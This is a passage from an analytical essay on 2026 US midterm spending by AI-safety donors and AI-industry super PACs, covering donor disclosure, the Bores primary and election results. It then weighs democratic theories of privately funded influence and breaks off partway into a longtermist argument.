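Several smaller groups joined in. Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). It attacks candidates Leading the Future supports. Gage places it and Tomorrow Together in a separate faction, "AI Populists", because they object more to who controls AI than to the technology's dangers. Transformer's tracker counts both as "pro-safety", so its total for that side includes groups that may not share the AI-risk donors' priorities.

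Some individuals gave in response to the industry's political fundraising. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that a rich and ruthless group would scare politicians into silence.

### Company, personal and charitable money

Press accounts often fail to distinguish between money from companies, their employees and philanthropies. Bloomberg Government's headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), for example, describes a gift that no candidate could benefit from directly. Anthropic (2026) has given Public First Action $40 million in two payments, on the condition that none of it is used to influence any candidate's election.

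By its own figures, Public First Action has raised most of its money from donors other than Anthropic. The group said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so about $60 million must have come from others.

However, Anthropic's gift could make election spending easier even if its condition is met. If the company pays for polling, staff and public education, Public First Action can spend its other donors' money on elections. The gift also helps the group stay within the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work, because the more it spends on education, the more it is allowed to spend on campaigns.

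Executives also gave in their own names. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). OpenAI says the Brockmans also gave in a personal capacity. The same standard should apply to both gifts when judging whether they count as company influence.

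Ordinary employees mostly gave directly to campaigns, and the law caps donations to each candidate at $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Transformer found that by the end of March, the Anthropic employees who donated had given more than $12,500 each on average, spread across several candidates. OpenAI employees had given over $300,000 in total, and many of the largest donors appeared to work on safety.

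Philanthropic money is the hardest to find in these elections. Coefficient Giving's charitable grants could not lawfully pay for campaign advertisements, though its 501(c)(4) could pay for some election work. Curi mentions Coefficient Giving's long support for AI-safety groups but does not attribute any election spending to it. By April, only six people had given openly to the Public First super PACs, among them Jan Leike, Anthropic's head of alignment science. Some of the AI-risk donors may also have given through Public First Action, but outsiders cannot know. Judging by the named donors, people who work at AI companies or invest in technology paid for much more of this campaign than the foundations did.

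### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for the same election differ by tens of millions of dollars. Besides Curi's figure and the tracker's, the main totals come from UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which repeats a CNBC count; from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*; and from the Federal Election Commission (FEC) summaries in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*.

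| Count | For stricter rules | For lighter rules | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curi, October 14 | $48 million | Not given | Groups' spending and individuals' donations |
| CNBC, to October 20 | $39 million | $34 million | Groups' independent spending on candidates |
| Transformer tracker, November 6 | $44.4 million | $27.9 million | Super PACs' independent spending on candidates |
| NDTV Profit, after the election | Over $63 million | At least $54 million | Public First's own figure; Leading the Future's spending |
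| FEC summary, to October 14 | Not applicable | $76 million in, $52 million out | Leading the Future's main committee |

Leading the Future's reported spending on candidates is much smaller than the total it announced raising. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported the network's announcement that it had raised more than $140 million. Its main committee received $76 million. Part of the difference is a second $25 million that the Brockmans backed out of giving. The committee paid out $52 million, of which $47 million went to other committees, so adding that $47 million to what Think Big and American Mission spent would count the same dollars twice. The network had spent $28.4 million on candidates by mid-October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

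On the other side, Curi's total is higher than the tracker's even though it stops three weeks earlier, probably because it includes personal donations to campaigns, which are not independent spending. Public First's own figure is harder to explain, because it is almost $19 million higher than the tracker's total for all pro-safety groups combined. It may include issue advertisements, or work in state races, that federal filings leave out.

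CNBC's count and the tracker's are the best for comparing the two sides, because each uses the same definition for both. The groups that wanted stricter rules outspent the industry's network by about 15% in one count and nearly 60% in the other. This weakens the usual defence that AI-safety money merely offsets a richer opponent, at least for advertising about candidates in 2026. The defence is stronger if the comparison includes the industry donors' other political giving. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million.

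### How a donor's name disappears

Suppose an investor gives $1 million to Public First Action without conditions. The group keeps her name private and gives the money to Jobs and Democracy, which must report its donors and truthfully names Public First Action as the source. Jobs and Democracy then spends the money on a television advertisement under its own name. A voter who looks up Jobs and Democracy in the FEC's records can find Public First Action, but not the investor.

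If the investor had given to the Public First super PAC instead, as Amodei did, her name would have been public. That super PAC also passed nearly all its money to the two partisan super PACs, so the voter would have needed one more search to find her name.

The $5.5 million that Transformer found in April went by the first route, and the total has since more than quadrupled. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) uses FEC filings to show that Public First Action gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First. If Public First Action respected Anthropic's condition, all $24.3 million came from donors whom the filings do not name.

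Transformer called this ironic, since Public First Action had put "Accountability and Transparency" at the top of its list of AI policy issues. The group declined to comment on its donors. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, did not answer the criticism but said the group was amplifying the public's call for safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were trying to buy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, said that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". He said he was giving to counteract as much of the industry's political spending as he could.

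Cohen is right that the practice is common. Transformer also conceded that publishing a model's dangers and publishing a campaign's donors serve different purposes. But a group that tells the public not to take AI companies at their word is in a poor position to ask for trust about its own money. Transformer made the criticism even though Coefficient Giving is its main donor.

Leading the Future looked better by comparison in April, when Transformer found that it disclosed all its donors. However, the AI company Perplexity, a government contractor barred from spending on elections, had given it $100,000 through a technically separate entity. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that almost certainly has other donors it does not name, but that group is not the network's main tool in elections.

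The contrast was less clear by October. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleged that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The allegation seems to concern who received the money, since Leading the Future was sending it. If it is correct, both networks concealed information about their money, with Leading the Future hiding its recipients and the other network its sources.

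### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. When he ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him, and the Public First network spent about $15 million for him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, added nearly $2 million through his own super PAC, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) put total spending in support of Bores at about $19 million, and KERA News (2026) put spending for and against him by AI and technology groups at more than $29 million.

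In June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Bores lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents by more than two to one. Leading the Future succeeded in defeating him, but the winner wants much the same thing he does. The $8 million spent against Bores could have decided the race, since he lost by four points, but it's hard to tell. His own side's money may have hurt him too, because his rivals used Public First's support to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires.

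Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about what other legislators would learn from the race. If so, the plan seems to have backfired. OpenAI employees were so angry about the race that Brockman withdrew his second $25 million. Ron Conway, a Democratic investor who had given to the network, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

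### What the November results can and cannot tell us

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates in November, and 41 of them won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. But most of Leading the Future's winners were running in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) concludes that in the competitive races, most of the money from crypto and AI super PACs backed losers.

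Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general-election race. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, according to Stan, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". The Republicans the network backed in two competitive House races, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost.

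A candidate's party seems to have mattered far more than support from Public First, Brad Carson's network. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's AI law. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska an exception. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but they do not show that his network's money caused them.

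The smaller groups' perfect record has a similar explanation. Gage reports that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. The Ohio Republican Jon Husted is on both groups' lists, so there were only ten candidates. Nine were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth was Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whose opponent was a democratic socialist (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). A swing from Republicans to Democrats cannot explain his defeat, though a general turn to the left might.

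Primaries are a better test of the money's effect because both candidates belong to the same party. They also received about three-quarters of the money, by CNBC's count. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee, backed by more than $1.6 million from a Public First super PAC, held off a progressive challenger. Bores had about twelve times as much money behind him and lost. Two races are too few to establish what effect the money has, but they give no reason to think that it reliably wins seats.

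### Do voters' decisions answer the bypass charge?

Elections seem to answer the charge that donors bypass the public, since the public casts the votes. David Primo, a political scientist, told Good Morning America that the AI groups were spending to convince voters, not to bribe anyone or act in secret, and that this "might actually be democracy functioning really well". He is right that a campaign is more open than a private briefing for congressional aides, because opponents can see the advertisements and reply to them, and voters can remove a representative two years later. But he understates the secrecy, given the $24.3 million.

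The bigger problem with this answer is that voters often did not know the campaign was about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that the networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for fighting "MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, Public First's super PACs also tailored their messages about Trump to each party's voters. Someone who votes for Gober because he supports Trump has not endorsed any view of AI regulation.

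Voters did hear about AI from other campaigns. ynet reports that Democrats ran 659 advertisements mentioning data centres, after running none between 2020 and 2024. Voters also decided an AI question directly in 41 local ballot measures, which covered only data centre construction, and sided against data centres in 40 of them. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects the new Congress to pass a strong AI law, but he too thinks that AI did not decide most people's votes.

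Elections make the inequality worse. It would take more than 3,500 people, each giving one candidate the legal maximum, to match the Brockmans' $25 million, and most Americans could not afford that maximum. Money also matters before anyone votes, because a candidate who cannot raise enough may never run a serious campaign. Having rival donors does not remove this inequality. Molly White told Michigan Public that the fight mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, and on that view voters were hearing from the same industry on both sides.

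Donors have less control over the winners than their critics sometimes imply. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, now calls for federal guardrails on AI. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But donors need far fewer allies to block a law than to pass one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block them. Leading the Future may therefore still get what it wants from a Congress that mostly disagrees with it.

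### Disclosure, independence and spending limits

In September 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that favours stricter campaign-finance rules, published a study of AI money that faults both sides. It puts OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz in one small group that pays to shape the rules for its own industry, while ordinary people's worries about jobs, privacy and the environment go unheard. It describes the group's donations as an open effort to elect friendly candidates. That description is unfair to Anthropic if the condition on its $40 million in gifts held, though the company was still paying to influence a debate about its own regulation.

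The study proposes three kinds of reform, beginning with stronger disclosure. A rule requiring super PACs to name the people behind a nonprofit's gift would have revealed who gave the $24.3 million. Public First Action could also publish the names without waiting for a law, if the donors agreed.

Its second proposal is to make super PACs genuinely independent of candidates, with enforced rules. The pro-safety side faces questions here too. Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores with money from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, had such close ties to his campaign that a watchdog raised concerns about possible illegal coordination.

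The third is to end unlimited election spending by companies and wealthy individuals. This would address the inequality most directly, but it would require a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal. Even then, well-paid employees of AI companies could keep giving $7,000 to each candidate they liked.

Political parties can act on their own. The Democratic National Committee has told candidates for its 2028 presidential nomination that they may have to denounce some advertisements from super PACs and 501(c)(4)s to take part in its debates. The groups can still run the advertisements. If a similar rule had covered the Manhattan primary, Bores might have had to disown most of the $19 million that others spent on his behalf, and Lasher might have had to disown the attacks on Bores that helped his own campaign.

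These remedies apply only to elections. A donor who could no longer fund a super PAC could still pay for a fellow in a senator's office or a report that the senator's staff would read, and far fewer voters would notice.

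## When is privately funded political influence compatible with democracy?

No large democracy has removed private money from political debate, because someone has to pay for every pamphlet, policy report and bus to a rally. Democratic theorists disagree about which privately funded influence is acceptable, and why. Their answers matter most for fellowships, think-tank grants and sponsored bills, which most voters never hear about.

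### Ten briefings for one legislator

Suppose a state legislator has to vote on a bill that would make AI developers hire outside auditors. Ten people brief her for an hour each. AI companies have paid for nine of the briefings, all against the bill. The tenth comes from a retired engineer who supports it and has driven to the capital at his own expense. At the next election, he and any company executive who lives in the district will each have one vote, but their opportunities for influence are unequal. The companies had nine hours of the legislator's attention, the engineer had one, and almost everyone else in the district had none.

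The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* uses the word "democracy" for both the formal equality of one person, one vote and a deeper equality in the discussion and coalition building that come before the vote. The ten briefings damage the deeper equality but leave the formal kind intact, so we can't judge them by the definition of democracy alone. We also need a view about why political equality matters.

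### What a rival lobby repairs

Pluralists believe that competing groups keep one another in check. James Madison made a version of this argument in 1787, when he wrote that a large republic would contain too many factions for any one of them to dominate easily. Robert Dahl and other political scientists developed it in the twentieth century. Suppose a legislator's diary shows nine briefings against audits and one in favour. A pluralist would see that one side is underrepresented, and that a philanthropist who paid for eight more briefings in favour would give each side nine. Defenders of the AI-risk donors rely heavily on this counterweight argument.

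The competitor might be missing because, as the economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965, a few people with a lot at stake organise more easily than many people with a little at stake each. An audit rule might cost each of five companies millions of dollars and make each of ten million residents very slightly safer, which is hardly worth taking a day off work to campaign for. Without a patron, the residents may never organise.

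The extra briefings do some good. The companies can no longer win simply because nobody else turned up. The legislator hears the best case for the bill from people with time to prepare it, and if a lobbyist misdescribes the text, as several opponents of SB 1047 did, someone is there to correct him.

New arguments do more good when they come from independent sources. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that a group's majority verdict becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each member is right more often than not and judges independently. Suppose nine advisers each have a 60% chance of being right about audits. If they reach their views separately, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. If all nine repeat one analysis, the figure stays at 60%. Eight donor-funded briefings that cite the same forecast of AI progress therefore give a legislator only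 one argument.

The counterweight argument also justifies privately funded influence only until the two sides are level. It cannot justify a nineteenth briefing, and it does little to justify the AI-safety side's lead in spending on candidates in 2026.

Suppose an employer in the district uses an AI scheduling program that has cut its home-care workers' shifts. The workers had no briefing when the companies had nine, and they still have none. Their position may be worse now, since the legislator has spent eighteen hours on audits instead of ten. Both lobbies have told her that audits are the important question about AI, and nobody has told her otherwise.

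Bellamy, Merkel and colleagues write in *Challenges of Inequality to Democracy* that poorer citizens often have distinct interests but fewer resources to press them, and that the main parties in America and Europe seem to have less and less room for those interests. The political theorist Phil Parvin, in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, accepts that lobbying is an important part of democracy and that rich organisations do not always get their way, but he thinks lobbying undermines democracy at a deeper level than spending. According to Loughborough University's *Phil Parvin*, his work describes lobby groups as filling a vacuum that absent citizens have left. Adding a rival lobby would fill more of that vacuum but would not bring those citizens back into politics.

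A donor could also pay for the care workers' briefing. That would get them heard this year, but after that they would depend on the donor staying interested in home care.

### Why egalitarians object even when the donor is right

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, has argued that justice requires citizens to have "equal resources to influence decisions". In a chapter by Bellamy and colleagues, he and his co-authors argue that people disagree about how to live together, and that each person understands their own situation better than other people's and tends to favour it, even when honestly trying to work out the common good. Any group that decides for everyone else will therefore tend to serve itself without meaning to. On this view, the only way to settle who decides while visibly treating everyone as equals is to give them an equal say.

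This argument is uncomfortable for sincere donors because it applies even if they have done nothing wrong. Even if the philanthropist is right that audits would prevent a disaster, she has had a say that the care workers could not have had, and they have no way to check whether her view of the common good leaves them out.

Egalitarians of this kind want equal opportunity, so a resident who could have briefed the legislator but chose not to has no complaint. The care workers do have a complaint, because they never had that choice.

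Christiano's *Money in Politics* (2012) lists four ways in which money affects a political system. It can buy votes, act as a gatekeeper to the agenda, shape public and legislative opinion, or work as an independent power outside politics. Nobody has shown that the AI-risk donors buy legislators' votes. Sponsored bills give them some influence over the agenda, and think-tank grants help them shape opinion. But they have very little of the fourth kind of power, which belongs mainly to companies. Bellamy and colleagues give the example of a firm that threatens to move elsewhere if a legislature regulates or taxes it. A philanthropist cannot threaten to take jobs away. Even if companies and donors briefed a legislator equally often, the companies would have more power over the legislator, which counts in the donors' favour.

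The most serious reply to the egalitarians is David Estlund's *Political Quality* (2000). Estlund points out that equal influence is easy to achieve if nobody minds bad decisions. A coin toss gives everyone the same influence, and so would a vote without discussion. But people also want good laws, which fuller discussion tends to produce. If influence can be made equal only by reducing discussion, the harm to the laws may outweigh the gain in equality.

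Estlund modelled his view on John Rawls's treatment of income. Rawls allowed some people to earn more if this benefited even the worst off, but he required political influence to be roughly equal. The usual explanation is that influence is competitive, so one person's gain is another's loss. Estlund answered that a person with a smaller share of influence might still be better off overall if the laws improve enough.

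In the legislator example, the care workers might therefore rationally accept the philanthropist's eight briefings if good audits protect them too. But Estlund's argument justifies inequality only when it brings some benefit. He wrote that the wealthy may have more influence than others, "though not as much more as they now have", and that great inequality damages decisions. Whether inequality brings a benefit here depends on the alternatives. Congress could hire AI experts with public money at modest cost and get the same knowledge with less inequality. Until it does, the donors can say that the real choice is between their experts and too few experts.

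### Can opponents see the argument and answer it?

Deliberative democrats think a law is legitimate when it comes out of a public exchange of reasons among equals. On this view, if a think-tank report changes a senator's mind because its evidence is good, and critics can read it and reply, the process has worked as it should. Deliberative democrats are much more troubled by a proposal that circulates privately among legislators' aides, as Jeff Alstott's licensing plan did.

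Every legislator needs staff who can tell her in private that her favourite idea is foolish, so the standard cannot require all advice to be public. But deliberative democrats can reasonably ask her to give her reasons in public when she acts on the advice, so that opponents can answer the argument even if they never see the advice itself.

Even donors who publish everything do not meet the whole standard. Joshua Cohen, whom Estlund quotes, describes an ideal procedure in which the existing distribution of power and resources does not affect anyone's chance to contribute. Critics can respond to a published report funded by a billionaire, but only those with the time and training to write a reply can make much use of that opportunity.

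The three accounts give different verdicts on each channel:

| | Fellowship | Think-tank grant | Sponsored bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pluralists** | Acceptable if offices that reject the donor's views can get fellows too | Acceptable if think tanks with opposing views also find money | Acceptable, since opponents can organise against it |
| **Egalitarians** | A donor chooses the subject on which an office gets free help | A donor chooses which questions get years of paid study | Few citizens could pay anyone to draft a law |
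| **Deliberative democrats** | Hard to defend, because the advice is private | Easy to defend if the report is public and names its funder | Easy to defend after introduction, harder while sponsors are drafting it |

A sponsored bill is easier to defend on deliberative grounds than a privately funded fellow, even though the bill could bind a whole state and the fellow cannot bind anyone. Opponents can read the bill and know when they can argue against it, whereas the fellow's legislative subsidy (the help the fellow gives legislators) may never come up at a hearing.

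### Does Reich's defence of foundations cover advocacy?

Other taxpayers help pay for much philanthropy, which makes it different from ordinary lobbying. If a tax deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar to a donor, a $10 million gift to a think tank costs her $6.5 million, and the public forgoes the other $3.5 million. She would generally get no deduction for giving the same sum to a 501(c)(4) organization, and a company generally gets none for its lobbying.

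Stanford political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society* that foundations turn "plutocratic voices" into permanent institutions. Foundations have little accountability, can follow a donor's wishes forever, and receive generous tax subsidies. In *Rob Reich Responds* (2018), he restated the thesis of his book *Just Giving* that philanthropy deserves scrutiny rather than automatic gratitude.

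He does not want to abolish foundations, because he thinks they can still serve democracy. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* identifies two values in his account, pluralism and discovery. Foundations can support pluralism by paying for public goods that the government's orthodoxy overlooks. They can support discovery by funding experiments that may take decades to produce results. A company usually needs a profit sooner than that, and a politician needs results before the next election. Foundations can wait because they answer to neither customers nor voters, so their lack of accountability, normally a fault, is useful here.

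Reich also limits what foundations should do with that freedom. *Whither Big Philanthropy*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes his view that foundations should take the risks and government should expand a programme once it has been shown to work and has public support. His examples are the 911 emergency number and Pell Grants for students, both of which started as philanthropic experiments.

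Much of what the AI-risk donors fund fits this division of labour. A researcher who spends five years looking for a way to detect deception in an AI model is doing the kind of work Reich has in mind. A fellowship can also fit if it tests whether Congress needs a permanent service, as TechCongress's digital fellowship did.

A sponsored bill is much harder to fit into Reich's scheme, in which the public decides whether to expand an experiment after seeing the results. The sponsors of SB 1047 asked the legislature to impose a rule on every large developer from the start. They could reply that someone has to tell legislators when an experiment has worked, and that a state law is an experiment that other states can learn from. The first reply is sound, but it covers only advocacy for something already tried. As for the second, a company cannot opt out of a state's experiment, and a law is harder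 to end than a grant.

Catastrophic risk raises a further difficulty, because nobody can run a trial to see whether a rule prevents a disaster that has never happened. But donors could test parts of a rule, for example by hiding known flaws in an AI model and seeing how many the auditors find. Reich's defence would apply much better to a bill based on results like that than to one based on an argument alone.

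The pluralist defense of private funding fits advocacy better, because a donor who backs an unpopular argument adds to the range of views the public can choose from. But if a few donors supply most of the money in a field, the range of views within that field shrinks, even as the public gets more views to choose from overall.

Some critics doubt that discovery justifies even the experiments. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* suggests that the argument may prove too little, because about 90% of American foundations have no expiry date and it's not obvious that discovery requires an institution to last forever. If discovery does require this, the article suggests, the argument may prove too much, because it's unclear what would stop such foundations from displacing public goods that a democratic people ought to provide for itself.

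### Two objections that good results cannot answer

Lechterman (2022), in *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, treats philanthropy first as a political phenomenon and examines the institutions that shape donors' choices, whereas effective altruists usually defend a grant by estimating how much good it does. Capital Research Center (2024) quotes his claim that philanthropy with good intentions, careful strategy and impressive results can still "flout and even corrode" democracy. According to UK Fundraising's *The Tyranny of Generosity*, he worries that private wealth may rival a community's authority over its own affairs.

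On that view, the donors' advocacy is in some ways easier to defend than their other work. A philanthropist who asks a legislature for mandatory audits leaves the decision with elected officials, but one who pays a private group to test AI models partly takes over that decision if the group's tests become the industry's standard. Reich's defence instead favours private experiments over advocacy. A donor who wanted to satisfy both men could pay for experiments, publish the results and let the legislature decide what to do with them.

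In *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, Emma Saunders-Hastings focuses on how philanthropy affects relationships. She argues in Examining Ethics' *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022) that looking at charity only through ethics misses how it changes personal and political relations between people. Open Road Media's *Private Virtues, Public Vices* lists two of these harms: the wealthy gain outsize influence in public life, and donors gain paternalistic power over their beneficiaries. A gift can therefore help people while leaving them subordinate to the donor.

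In AI policy, the organizations most clearly subordinate to a donor are grantees that depend on a single one, as Georgetown's CSET did in 2023. A congressional office that hosts a donor-funded fellow is in a much stronger position, because it can dismiss the fellow and continue its work.

It is less clear whether the donors are paternalistic towards the public. Paternalism usually means overriding people's judgement about their own good, whereas audits stop a company from endangering others. The donors come closer to paternalism when they decide that the public ought to worry more about extinction than about jobs, but even then they are trying to change the minds of people who remain free to ignore them.

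### Do officials already follow the rich?

How much this matters depends partly on whether elected officials respond to ordinary people. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study of the question in 2014. According to Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen's summary in *The Wealth-Power Nexus*, they compared the answers to 1,779 survey questions about policies before Congress with what happened. A change occurred about 18% of the time when fewer than one in five people at the 90th percentile of income supported it, and 45% of the time when four in five did. The preferences of people on median incomes had no statistically significant effect. In an earlier paper, which Enns quotes, Gilens had called policy "virtually unrelated" to what low- and middle-income citizens wanted when their views differed from those of the affluent.

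Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When Do the Rich Win* found that the rich and the middle class agreed on more than 90% of 1,779 policy questions, and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements. If the groups had disagreed on exactly a tenth of the questions, the rich would have won about 94 and the middle class about 84. That is a small advantage, but it could still matter a great deal if the victories were on taxes.

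Peter Enns added in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that two groups can differ in how strongly they support policies and still rank them in the same order. Suppose 80% of affluent people and 65% of middle-income people want one policy, while 40% and 30% want another. Support differs between the groups on both policies, but a government that adopts only the first does what a majority of each group wants.

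Gilens did not accept this as a defence of American democracy. In his reply, *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, he considered why middle-income people do not elect politicians who would represent them better. Enns's answer was that they usually get the policies they prefer anyway. But if they get them only because the affluent happen to agree, they have no protection when the two groups disagree.

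The argument resumed in May 2026, when Enns published *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. He attributes the original finding to the decision to look only at policies on which the groups' support differed. He argues that this introduced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. The invented figures below show how the paradox can hide the influence of the middle. They assume equal numbers of proposals in each filled cell of the two middle columns.

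| Support among the middle | Share adopted, of proposals the affluent like more | Share adopted, of proposals the middle likes more | Share adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | None in this group | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 70% | None in this group | 40% | 40% |

Within each group of proposals, 20 more percentage points of support from the middle raise the chance of adoption by 20 points, but the middle seems to have no effect when the groups are combined. The affluent still have influence in this example, because among proposals with 50% support from the middle, those the affluent like more pass three times as often. So correcting the paradox can refute the claim that officials ignore ordinary people without showing that everyone has equal influence.

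Neither side of this debate has measured the influence of people as rich as Dustin Moskovitz or Marc Andreessen. Their data on the affluent describe households at about the 90th percentile of income, which cannot fund a think tank. In an exchange on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), Enns agreed that such surveys provide little information about the actual rich. The blogger found it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the top. That seems right, but it is a guess, and critics who cite Gilens and Page against billionaire donors go well beyond the study's data.

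Enns also argued that if officials really ignored most voters, the public could do nothing about it. He thinks policy does respond to the public, and that more political engagement could make it respond more.

### Why agreement is not permission

Even if privately funded policy matched public opinion perfectly, part of the bypass charge would remain unanswered. If most people in a town wanted a 30-mile-an-hour limit on the main street, a rich resident could put up convincing signs for that limit. The limit would then match public opinion, but nobody with authority would have set it. Residents who changed their minds couldn't vote to change the limit or hold an official responsible for it, and the rich resident could lower it to 20 the next month without asking them.

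The town lacks authorisation. A decision is authorised when someone answerable to the public has made it and can reverse it. Authorisation can also exist without congruence, as it did when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The veto probably went against public opinion, but Californians had elected him to make such decisions and could punish him for it.

The AI-risk donors do not make laws themselves. When a legislature adopts a draft they paid for, the law gets its authority from the legislators' votes, regardless of who wrote the first version. The donors' defenders are right about that much, and their argument does not depend on polling.

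Polls also don't help with the earlier stage, when someone chooses which proposals legislators will consider. Most residents of the legislator's district might approve of audits if a pollster asked, but nobody asked them whether she should spend eighteen hours on audits and none on scheduling software. Her election authorizes her, not the donor, to make that choice. She used that authority if she looked at her diary and decided that audits deserved the time, but if she never noticed that she was choosing, the donor and the companies together made the choice for her.

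### If the experts know best, why shouldn't they decide?

The case for donor-funded expertise can commit what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he replied to the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more political power. Estlund granted that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones to make. His objection, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", was that this knowledge does not entitle them to rule.

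Estlund argues that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to make the laws. If it did, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true. Hardly anyone accepts this, and the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics. Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including those who turn out to be mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise, and few claims to superior political wisdom would meet that condition.

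In *Why Not Epistocracy*, Estlund adds what he calls the demographic objection to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund accepts that education helps people govern well, but the people who have it may share some other trait that makes their judgement worse. If those who sought education happened to be more racist than everyone else, their racism could cancel out the benefit of what they had learned. Similarly, AI experts who met through one movement and learned from the same forecasts may know far more than a senator about how AI models work and still share a blind spot about home-care workers, whom few of them have met.

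*Estlund on Epistocracy* contends that Estlund's argument does not block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further and argues, in an article described in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. By contrast, the AI-risk donors want to advise legislators whom everyone may vote for or against.

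Donors can answer Estlund that the advisers they fund persuade legislators but do not rule. This answer is mostly a good one, since a legislator can listen to a philanthropist's experts and still vote against audits. Estlund would accept the principle. He says in *Political Quality* that he knows of no democratic theorist who regrets the extra influence people gain by offering good reasons.

But in the ten briefings, money got the adviser into the legislator's office, where the adviser's reasons may then persuade her. The care workers might have had an excellent argument too. One can approve of influence through reasons without approving of a system in which people need a patron before anyone will listen to them.

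Persuasion also becomes more like rule when the listener cannot judge what she hears. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's directives are of little use to someone who finds it as hard to work out what the expert requires as to assess the reasons directly. Legislators face a version of this problem with advice. A senator who cannot tell whether an AI model is dangerous may also be unable to tell which expert to believe, and may end up trusting the one who works closest to her office.

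A rival lobby can help with that, though it doesn't help the care workers. The legislator could have each side's expert question the other in front of her, then ask both what they had left out. She would probably learn more from an hour of this than from eighteen separate briefings, and she would have time left to call the care workers.

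## Can duties to future people justify going around a present majority?

Care workers who never get a briefing from their legislator can still vote against her. Someone who will be born in 2150 cannot, and may have to live with what she decides. Longtermists build an argument on this difference, and in its strongest form it would excuse donors for having more political influence than other citizens:

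1. Our choices will affect people who are not yet born, sometimes irreversibly.
2. People have a claim to some say in decisions that affect them.
3. Future people cannot vote, so they can have a say only if someone alive speaks for them.
4. Majorities, and the politicians they elect, neglect future people.
5. Those who speak for future people may therefore seek more influence than their own numbers warrant.

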